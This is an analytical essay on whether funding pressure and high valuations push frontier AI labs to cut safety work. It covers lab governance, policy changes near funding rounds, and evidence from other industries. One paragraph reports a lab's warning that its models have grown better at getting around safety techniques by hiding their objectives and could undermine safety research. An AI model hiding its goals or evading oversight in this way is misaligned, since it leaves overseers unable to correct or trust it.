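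A lab that is short of money may not be able to delay a release. Suppose it has $8 billion left, spends $4 billion a month more than it earns, and needs its next model to bring in customers or new investors. It can't afford three extra months of testing, however worried its staff are. With $40 billion, it could afford the delay, and it could also hire more safety researchers and give them more compute without taking either from its other work.

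Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model offers some support for this argument. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, the extra resources may make AGI safer, because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Above a critical number of firms, the effect reverses. Cheap capital could therefore make a small industry safer, but it could also bring in new competitors and push the industry past that number.

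A valuation can also be high because investors accept a lower return, as in Caballero's model of an AI boom. A lower required return makes distant profits more valuable, which gives a lab more reason to survive to earn them. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a lower discount rate either favours a safe pace over a race or makes no difference. In Gan's model, however, this effect is weak compared with that of competition for the prize. A lab in that model accepts a month of delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, and halving the discount rate lowers that threshold only to 7.9.

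Some evidence from other industries supports the argument that rich companies have more to lose. Michael Keeley found in "Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking" (1990) that American banks with more valuable franchises took fewer risks. But a bank's franchise is mostly the profits it expects to keep earning if it avoids failure, while much of a lab's valuation may depend on beating its rivals, which would give it a reason to take risks.

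Labs can also earn money by being safe, because customers don't want products that fail. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should lead AI companies to spend heavily on preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophes. A valuable business is therefore likely to encourage work on ordinary reliability more than work on the worst risks.

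The lab may not bear the cost of even ordinary accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a lab that sells access to its AI to firms that build products with it. The firms pay for any accidents, and the lab faces no liability or loss of reputation. The lab can still profit from safety work if that work makes the firms willing to pay more for access, but it may invest too little in safety.

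A rich lab could also slow down on its own and hope that others follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should respond to a credible commitment to caution by slowing down too. But Gan finds that if one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if all three labs almost stopped theirs.

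In theory, a speculative premium is more worrying than a high valuation in general. Investors disagree more about what a lab might win than about what it already earns, so a premium probably raises the apparent value of leading more than that of the existing business. This encourages racing if the lab's managers share the optimists' beliefs or plan to sell shares at the optimists' price. Managers who think the market is too optimistic and intend to keep their shares have no extra reason to race. For them, the premium is mainly a way to raise money cheaply, which they could spend on either speed or safety.

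## What do the labs' conduct and governance show?

No frontier lab has admitted to cutting safety work to support its share price, and no published study has measured whether any lab did. Indirect evidence comes from the labs' rules on who can overrule whom, what Anthropic told investors before it went public, and when labs changed their safety policies.

### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who delay a model on safety grounds can therefore defend the decision in court even if it costs shareholders money. But the law doesn't set how much weight each interest gets,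 so a board could also side with shareholders nearly every time. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, not people harmed by a model.

Two groups share control of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has room for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Neither this share nor the trust's shares pay their holders anything.

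*Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, describes limits on both powers. The founders have their 50.1% only when most of them agree. The trust lacks full control over one of its four directors. If it wants to appoint that director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can refuse and put the question to a staff vote. In a serious dispute, the trust could count on three seats and the founders on three, and the staff might decide the seventh. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

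The trust has had little time to use its power. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. The four current trustees are a former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

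Outsiders long had trouble judging the trust. AI Lab Watch, a website that monitored the labs' safety practices, complained that shareholders could apparently overrule it and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

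The filing included the trust agreement, but few outside shareholders could enforce it. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. If those are the Class A shares, 10% is about 775 million shares, worth $85 billion at $110 each. The trustees, the company and the founders have their own rights to enforce the agreement.

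### What can a share price still influence?

Dissatisfied investors can't replace Anthropic's directors or force the company to sell itself, because the founders can outvote everyone else. A low share price therefore threatens its managers' jobs less than it would at an ordinary listed company. But the price still affects how much money Anthropic can raise by selling new shares, how well its share-based pay keeps staff, and how rich its founders are. The staff who might decide the seventh board seat also own shares, so they too have a financial interest in the price.

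OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows the risk of relying on formal powers. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, took him back four days later under pressure from staff and investors, and then lost most of the directors who had removed him. More than 90% of the staff had threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt.

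An independent review found that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman because trust had broken down, not because of worries about safety, so investors weren't reversing a safety decision. Loyalty to Altman may also have mattered more to the staff than money. Still, although the directors had the legal right to fire him, they couldn't keep him out when people whose jobs and wealth depended on the company objected.

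Most decisions about models are made without a board vote. According to Sharma, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. This safeguard is well placed because a lab racing its competitors would be likely to use that argument.

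Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay. Anthropic could afford such a delay, since its adjusted operating costs were about $15 billion in the third quarter and it has up to $250 billion from investors.

Under the earlier assumptions, where growth of 27% a year justified a valuation of $1.1 trillion, delaying all of Anthropic's future profits by three months would reduce its value by about 2.4%, or $26 billion. If investors also concluded that the company was falling behind and cut their growth forecast to 26%, that cut alone would reduce its value by about $84 billion. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* raises the possibility that analysts might call Anthropic slow and too cautious if OpenAI released a stronger model first. So a manager who cares about the share price has more reason to worry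 about what investors infer from a delay than about the delay itself, and would have less reason to worry if every lab had to wait.

### How does Anthropic describe danger and delay?

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some of its own people share this concern, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

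Some of the warnings are specific. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Capabilities might advance too fast for adequate safety measures to be developed. The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

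Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that these harms appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. This is unsurprising, since a prospectus is written to inform investors of what they might lose, but it means that any harm beyond what the company could pay for is left out. Chakravorti adds that Anthropic's separate reports on its public benefit describe its efforts but not their results.

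Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it can't. On slowing down, he finds that the company will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but wants any other restraint to apply to the whole industry. He concludes that Anthropic is trying to sound like a normal company and playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

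He may be right about the tone, but a prospectus is weak evidence of what a company will do. Investors can sue over a risk that the company left out, so lawyers have good reason to list too many. A promise to give up profits for safety could also put off buyers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public-benefit duty alone might lead some investors to pay less. If Anthropic did tone down its commitment to get a better price for its shares, that would show that investors influenced its wording, but not whether they influenced its decisions.

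Some of those decisions did cost money or cause delays. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company also acknowledged that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors. But a stolen model would also hurt its business, so shareholders had reason to want this delay.

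Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence that it will turn down business. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by designating it a security risk. Investors valued the company at $380 billion that month and at $965 billion in May. They evidently didn't penalize it much for the refusal, although its rapid growth could have hidden some loss of value. The dispute was also about how customers may use a model, and Anthropic might act differently if caution meant letting a rival get ahead.

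### Do labs that depend on investors behave differently?

If the need to sell shares makes labs race, a lab with a rich parent should be more careful than one without.

| Lab | Main sources of money | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers and share sales | The trust chooses four and the founders three |
| OpenAI | Customers and share sales | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation chooses all of them |
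| xAI | SpaceX, which has rocket and satellite revenue and sells shares | Elon Musk controls SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits, mostly from advertising | Alphabet's two founders hold about half the votes |

On paper, OpenAI has the strongest outside control. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and that its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee intervenes, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

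The foundation has a financial interest that Anthropic's trust lacks. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth $325 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If halting a release cut the valuation by a tenth, the foundation would lose $32.5 billion that it could have spent on charitable work. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

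xAI and Google DeepMind have no comparable trust or foundation. For them, restraint depends on a few controlling shareholders, who can ignore the share price if they want to but answer to nobody with a duty to put safety first.

The labs' safety records don't clearly depend on whether they are funded by outside investors or by profits. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded the companies' safety practices in its "AI Safety Index". Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. At the time, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all relied on outside investors, while Google and Meta could fund their AI work from profits. Google, though profitable, released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing a safety report on the model.

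This counts against a simple version of the theory, in which the source of a lab's money largely determines how careful it is, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. The sample is only five companies, and Anthropic would probably have scored well however it was funded, because its founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Google's managers may also want to please shareholders, as Polk and Sapienza found even at companies that sold no new shares.

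### Did safety rules change around funding rounds?

Anthropic made the most important change to a safety policy in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment and added an appendix on how Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. According to TIME, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it thinks both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

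The change came 12 days after Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion. Other labs also loosened their rules, or took less care, close to a funding round.

| Date | Decision | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | By this month, xAI has given up its status as a public benefit corporation | Raises $6 billion the same month |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Had announced a $40 billion round two weeks earlier |
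| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 without a safety report | Had raised $10 billion, half of it debt, about a week earlier |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | Had raised $30 billion 12 days earlier |

Labs raise money and revise their policies so often that some of these dates would be close together by chance. Anthropic lists five versions of its policy between January and July 2026, when it also announced two funding rounds. Two of the five versions came within two weeks of a round. About 58 of the 212 days in that period were that close to a round, so we would expect one or two such versions even if the timing were random.

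The table also leaves out decisions that favoured caution. In April 2026, about seven weeks before it raised $65 billion, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. A company that mainly wanted to impress investors with its sales might have released it to everyone.

Evidence on testing time and budgets is patchier. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster. In 2023 it had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, after OpenAI disbanded the team, that the team had never received that much. OpenAI's valuation had roughly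 tripled in the meantime, so a higher valuation didn't ensure that the team got the compute it was promised. That isn't evidence that investors wanted the compute spent elsewhere, and product teams were also short of it.

Anthropic said it dropped its commitment because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to the news site Firstpost. Google DeepMind's behaviour makes this explanation believable. In its February 2025 safety framework, DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protections may depend on whether other developers do something similar. It made its promises conditional on its rivals' actions a year before Anthropic did, even though it didn't need investors' money.

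Still, competition and investors' money are hard to separate. Anthropic's rivals can compete as hard as they do partly because investors keep funding them. High valuations across the industry could therefore have pushed Anthropic to weaken its policy even if its own investors never asked it to.

### Why would a lab ask the government to slow it down?

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many people at these companies own shares whose value depends on fast progress, so the letter is evidence that owning such shares doesn't stop staff from publicly asking for restraint.

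Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

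These proposals are compatible with strong pressure to race. In Gan's model, labs that act alone accept much less delay than would serve their joint interests. A lab that would never slow down alone can therefore sincerely want a law that slows everyone. The law would also protect its share price, because investors couldn't take the delay as a sign that the lab was falling behind.

A less flattering explanation is that rules a rich lab can easily afford might keep out poorer competitors and so raise the rich lab's value. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). This objection applies better to the costs of testing and assessment than to the 60-to-90-day wait, which would fall on the labs with the strongest models.

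### Evaluators and resignations

Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to independent evaluations without waiting for a law. On 15 October 2026, less than two weeks before its filing, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. In "An update on independent evaluators", it explained that it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in "Our first phase of embedded assessments", OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators also publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

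This is a real loss of secrecy, and an embarrassing report could hurt a newly listed company's share price. But neither company has given the evaluators power to stop a release, and paying a few outsiders costs little compared with months of delay. The evaluators' presence shows that the labs will accept scrutiny, which conflicts with racing much less than a unilateral slowdown would.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter "AISN #81". The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, speaking for himself, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

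By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary ("OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...", Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

Both men's warnings deserve weight, because they knew their companies from the inside and people who quit a lab before it goes public may give up a lot of money. But the warnings are weak evidence about valuations. Someone who leaves because a lab is moving too fast may be unable to tell whether its managers were thinking about investors, rivals or customers. Colleagues who were satisfied with the lab's caution also had no reason to say so publicly.

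### Investors or other motives?

The labs' leaders would have reasons to hurry even if nobody could trade their companies' shares. Amodei is still building AI, although Nolan reports that he puts the chance that it destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In an essay quoted by EconoTimes, Amodei argued that building too fast is reckless but that holding back "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Someone who believes that a more careful lab should develop advanced AI first, or that a democracy should develop it before China, will want to keep up regardless of valuation.

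Customers also push labs to release models quickly. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. If customers leave within months when a rival has a better model, a lab loses revenue whether or not its shares trade. For Anthropic, which earns a profit from customers and has plenty of cash, the risk of losing customers is probably a stronger everyday pressure than its share price. OpenAI needs both customers and new investors, so it is a better place to look for an effect of valuations.

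These motives should affect the timing of releases differently. If fear of China matters most, releases should speed up after a strong Chinese model appears. If customers matter most, releases should speed up after any rival's release that takes away business. Pressure from investors should be greatest before a funding round, a set of quarterly results or a date when insiders can sell shares. Belief in the mission should change little from month to month.

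To tell them apart, researchers would need to know when each major model finished training, how long testers had with it, when it was released, and how long any delay lasted and why. They would also need quarterly figures for each lab's safety staff and the share of its compute used for safety work, as well as the dates when managers' shares vest. The labs publish only fragments of this information.

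Even with those records, simply comparing share prices with testing times would be misleading, because a very capable new model both raises a lab's share price and makes the lab eager to release it. Researchers would have to look at price changes with other causes, such as a fall in the whole stock market, and compare Google DeepMind, which doesn't sell its own shares, with labs that do.

Suppose that before such a fall, every lab tests its models for 30 days. Afterwards, the labs that depend on investors test for 36 days and Google DeepMind for 32. The estimated effect of the lower share prices would be the difference, four more days of testing. If testing at the investor-funded labs dropped to 26 days instead, the estimate would be six fewer days, which would suggest that a shortage of money makes labs hurry more than high valuations do. Each lab releases only a few major models a year,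 so researchers would need years of data to tell differences this small from chance. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to start recording testing times now, if their agreements let them publish the figures.

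## What happened to research and safety when money ran short in the past?

No frontier lab has yet been through a long shortage of money, so the evidence on how a lab might respond comes from other industries. Some of it is about what booms leave behind, such as railway lines, fibre-optic cable and research. The rest is about whether companies under financial pressure injure more workers, have more accidents or sell more faulty products.

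### Railways and fibre-optic cable

In the British railway mania of the 1840s, share prices peaked in 1845 and fell by about two thirds over the next five years. Construction spending didn't peak until 1847, when it reached almost 7% of national income. Investors had bought their shares with a small deposit and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it, so many kept paying for new lines long after share prices had started to fall.

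The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues in "Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets" (2010) that these investors could have seen that the railways were a poor investment. Reliable figures on demand for transport showed that the planned lines couldn't earn what their backers expected, and influential critics attacked the boom at the time. Shareholders lost money, but their investment gave the public thousands of miles of railway.

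The telecom boom of the late 1990s also produced far more capacity than customers wanted. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the amount of long-distance fibre grew fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data. Capacity therefore grew about 500-fold while demand grew about fourfold. In June 2001 only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Some of the rest was sensible spare capacity, since extra fibre costs little once a trench is open, but companies laid much of it expecting customers who never came.

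Telecom companies had borrowed heavily to build all this. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* put their debt at $650 billion. Between 2001 and 2004, 165 of them, with $749 billion of assets, filed for bankruptcy, according to Caslon Analytics. The industry's total revenue from telecom services kept rising during the crash, but not fast enough to repay what companies had borrowed.

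The companies then cut their investment sharply. The OECD's *After the Telecommunications Bubble* describes the effect on the whole economy as relatively small but the effect on equipment suppliers as severe. Shareholders and lenders took most of the direct losses. Global Crossing, which had built an international fibre network, listed assets of $22.4 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in 2002. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

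Less of the fibre proved useful than people often assume. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, Odlyzko (2023) has the impression that companies never used much of the fibre from around 2000, because better fibre came on the market. Some companies did pull the newer fibre through empty conduits left over from the boom. Odlyzko would like to see solid data on this.

AI chips lose their value much faster than railway lines and probably faster than fibre, so a crash would leave less usable equipment behind. Data-centre buildings and power connections might last, as the conduits did. The financial commitments are a closer parallel. Railway investors had to keep paying instalments and telecom companies had to keep paying their debts after optimism faded, and Anthropic has promised its cloud suppliers minimum payments. A company with large fixed payments has to cut elsewhere when money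 is short, and safety spending is exposed because few contracts require it.

### Research paid for with new shares

*Financing innovation and growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) found that young American high-tech companies spent more on research when they had more cash coming in or sold more shares, while mature companies' research spending didn't depend on either. The effect was large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the research boom of the 1990s.

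*Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* (Brown and Petersen, 2007) also covers the end of the boom. It compares companies that had listed since 1970 with older ones in six industries, including drugs, computers and electronic components. The newer companies depended on selling shares because many had little or no profit, and lenders are reluctant to accept research as collateral.

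| | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares sold by newer companies, in 2000 dollars | $8.5 billion | $45.3 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Research spending of the typical newer company, relative to its assets | 15.4% | 18.2% | 12.8% |
| Research spending of the typical older company, relative to its assets | 8.9% | 7.3% | 6.8% |

Share sales by the newer companies fell by 83% in two years, while the typical company's research fell by 30% relative to its assets. Brown and Petersen estimate that for each dollar less a company raised from new shares, it spent about 15 cents less on research that year. Companies evidently protected much of their research, but the typical newer company was doing less of it in 2002, relative to its size, than before the bubble.

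Brown and Petersen argue that a lack of good projects can't explain the fall, because older companies in the same industries had no such boom and bust. That comparison supports their argument but isn't conclusive, because newer companies may have sold more to the internet and telecom firms that were going bankrupt. If so, their prospects worsened along with their funding.

The boom did have lasting effects. By 2000 the newer companies were doing more than half of the research in five of the six industries, and some had overtaken their industry's former leaders. These results are most relevant to a lab that pays for research by selling shares, as OpenAI does, and least relevant to Google DeepMind. But they cover research of every kind, and a company that cuts its total research by 30% could cut safety research by much more or not at all.

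### Start-ups funded in hot markets

Plentiful money also changes which projects investors are willing to back. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2004. For each one, they measured how hot the market was by counting the other start-ups that got their first funding in the same quarter.

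Start-ups from hot markets failed more often. Moving from a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to a fairly busy one (the 75th) raised the chance of bankruptcy from 20% to 35%. But among start-ups that went public, the same change added about $54 million to the company's value on the day it listed, when the median value was $151 million. The successful start-ups from hot markets also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Careless investing during booms can't alone explain these results, because it should have made the successful start-ups worse too.

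Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that extra money led venture funds to back riskier start-ups, even when the money was unlikely to have been attracted by a rise in good but risky ideas. To isolate such money, they looked at how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new technology, but pension funds and endowments tend to give money to buyout and venture funds at the same time. The most experienced investors changed their choices too, so newcomers' inexperience can't explain the whole pattern.

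Start-up employees carried some of the risk. Bai (2025), in *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, found that start-up jobs created in hotter venture capital markets ended sooner, and that the people who held them were more likely to leave venture-backed companies altogether within two years. Scientists and engineers who joined in a boom were also promoted more slowly over the next two to five years.

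Some safety research resembles a risky start-up, because nobody knows whether it will work and any benefit may be years away. A lab with plenty of money may find such research easier to support. But investors in a risky start-up become rich if it succeeds, while a lab may earn nothing from research that protects outsiders. A boom doesn't guarantee that money is well spent. *Short-Term America Revisited?* argues that venture funding becomes much less effective when investors put too much into one sector, and that many dire predictions about downturns have been overstated.

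### Do companies short of money injure more workers?

Safety costs a factory money because it has to replace worn machines, train staff and stop production to repair faults. The savings from fewer accidents arrive slowly and are hard to measure, so a company that needs cash this year may cut safety spending even if that spending would eventually pay for itself.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tested this with injury records from 25,380 American workplaces, belonging to 2,251 companies, between 2002 and 2009. For the 7,918 workplaces that appeared more than once, they could check whether injuries changed when the owner's finances did. A typical increase in a company's debt, about 22% of its assets, was followed by a 5.6% rise in the injury rate the next year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%.

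Indebted companies might have more injuries for other reasons, such as bad management. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had but had no obvious connection to safety. For each event, they compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Effect on injuries, scaled to a large change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|
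| A one-off tax cut in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Those whose owners had foreign profits | 8.7% fewer |
| The credit freeze of 2007 and 2008 | Those whose owners had a lot of debt due | 11.9% more |
| Changes in the oil price | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | 8.4% fewer when the price rose |

The table shows what would happen if cash flow changed by 14.6% of assets and injuries responded in proportion, so its effects are larger than the ones Cohn and Wardlaw observed. The tax cut, for example, gave companies access to foreign profits worth about 4% of their assets, and injuries fell by about 2.4%.

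Each comparison also has weaknesses. The oil comparison covered only 19 producers. Before the credit freeze, injuries at the workplaces it affected were already following a different trend from injuries at the others. Randall Filer and Devra Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt had fewer violations in safety inspections, although their sample was small and a company can become more dangerous without breaking a rule. Still, a shortage of cash is the more likely cause, because bad management or dangerous machinery would have to produce the same pattern by coincidence in three unrelated events.

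Pressure from lenders seems to have a similar effect. When a company breaks the conditions of a loan, its lenders gain more say over how it spends money. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety (2023)* found that workplaces became less safe after companies broke such conditions.

These companies paid for many of the injuries themselves, through higher wages, insurance and lost production. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each extra injury cost the owner about $99,000, though they warn that the figure depends on many assumptions. If companies short of cash fail to prevent accidents that cost them this much, a lab could more easily fail to prevent harm to people outside the company.

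A factory that cuts its safety budget usually keeps running the same machines, however, while a lab that runs short of money may also have to train fewer and smaller models, which could reduce the danger as well as the protection. Factory injuries are also common enough for a company to notice within a year that it has cut too much, whereas a lab might get no warning before a rare disaster.

### Airline accidents and product recalls

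Studies of airlines and manufacturers are closer to the case of AI in that the people at risk include customers. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the profits of 35 large American airlines in one year with their accidents in the next, between 1957 and 1986. An airline with an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

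That estimate is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it is unlikely to exist only because well-run airlines had both higher profits and fewer accidents.

The effect seemed to come from smaller airlines, which had about 2% to 3% more accidents for each percentage point of profit margin they lost. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are so rare that this difference could be due to chance, so Rose also studied less serious events, such as near misses, that 26 airlines reported from 1981 to 1986. Small airlines reported 4% to 8% more of these events for each percentage point of lost margin, while large airlines reported fewer. Airlines can choose not to report a near miss, so these figures are less reliable than the accident counts.

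Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money or that inspectors may watch them more closely. If money kept large airlines safe, a lab with Anthropic's reserves should be able to stay safe too. The comparison with AI labs is less reassuring if inspectors were the reason, because American law gives no regulator similar power over frontier labs.

Debt is also linked to faulty products. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Two of the tests used sudden falls in a whole industry's cash flow, which an individual company's management couldn't have caused.

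Recalls are partly a choice, and companies short of money have good reason to avoid expensive ones, so they probably didn't have more recalls because they were more careful. Of these studies, the one on recalls offers the closest comparison to a lab releasing a model with too little testing. The comparison works best for faults that customers notice and can trace to the seller. Customers would have more trouble noticing that a model had helped someone else plan an attack.

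### Pressure in good times

Companies can neglect safety without being short of money. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied companies whose profits met or barely beat stock-market analysts' forecasts. Investors can punish a small miss severely. For example, eBay's share price fell 22% after its quarterly profit came in one cent a share below the forecast, according to Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

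Caskey and Ozel's data covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, according to MetroForensics (2017). About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that just met their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. After adjusting for other differences between the companies, Caskey and Ozel estimated the gap at 5% to 15%.

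At companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were more common where managers had cut optional spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each employee produced more. This fits the idea that managers met the forecasts by saving on safety and speeding up work. But a company with an unexpected rush of orders might also work its staff harder and end up near its forecast, so the pattern doesn't prove that managers did this.

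This result is especially relevant because the comparison group includes companies that missed their forecasts. Many of them must have been in worse financial condition, yet their workers were safer. Workers seem to have been at greater risk when a company could still reach its target than when it had already missed it. Peter Madsen found something similar among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. They were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*.

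Rose found that accidents rose as profits fell, which is hard to reconcile with Madsen's finding. Both can be partly right if small airlines become less safe when they lose money and any airline is tempted to save on maintenance when a small saving would let it reach its target. The two studies also cover different periods and carriers, so they don't directly contradict each other.

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers in 2005. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the US Chemical Safety Board, which put part of the blame on a decision not to replace a worn valve because of pressure to cut costs. BP was making billions of dollars in profit at the time, so a site can have a tight budget even when the company is rich.

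Attention from the stock market isn't always bad for safety, however. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow. Their managers were also more likely to discuss safety when they presented results. Analysts may therefore improve safety when they ask about it and harm it when managers try to meet their forecasts.

Caskey and Ozel also found that the link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more, and at companies with many government contracts, which a bad safety record can put at risk. In each setting, someone makes the company pay attention to injuries even when it is close to a target. Labs have few such checks. Their staff aren't unionised, and their insurance premiums don't rise when they shorten their tests. Anthropic, which listed in November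 2026, will now have quarterly forecasts to meet, and the pressure to meet them could affect it even while its business is growing.

### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

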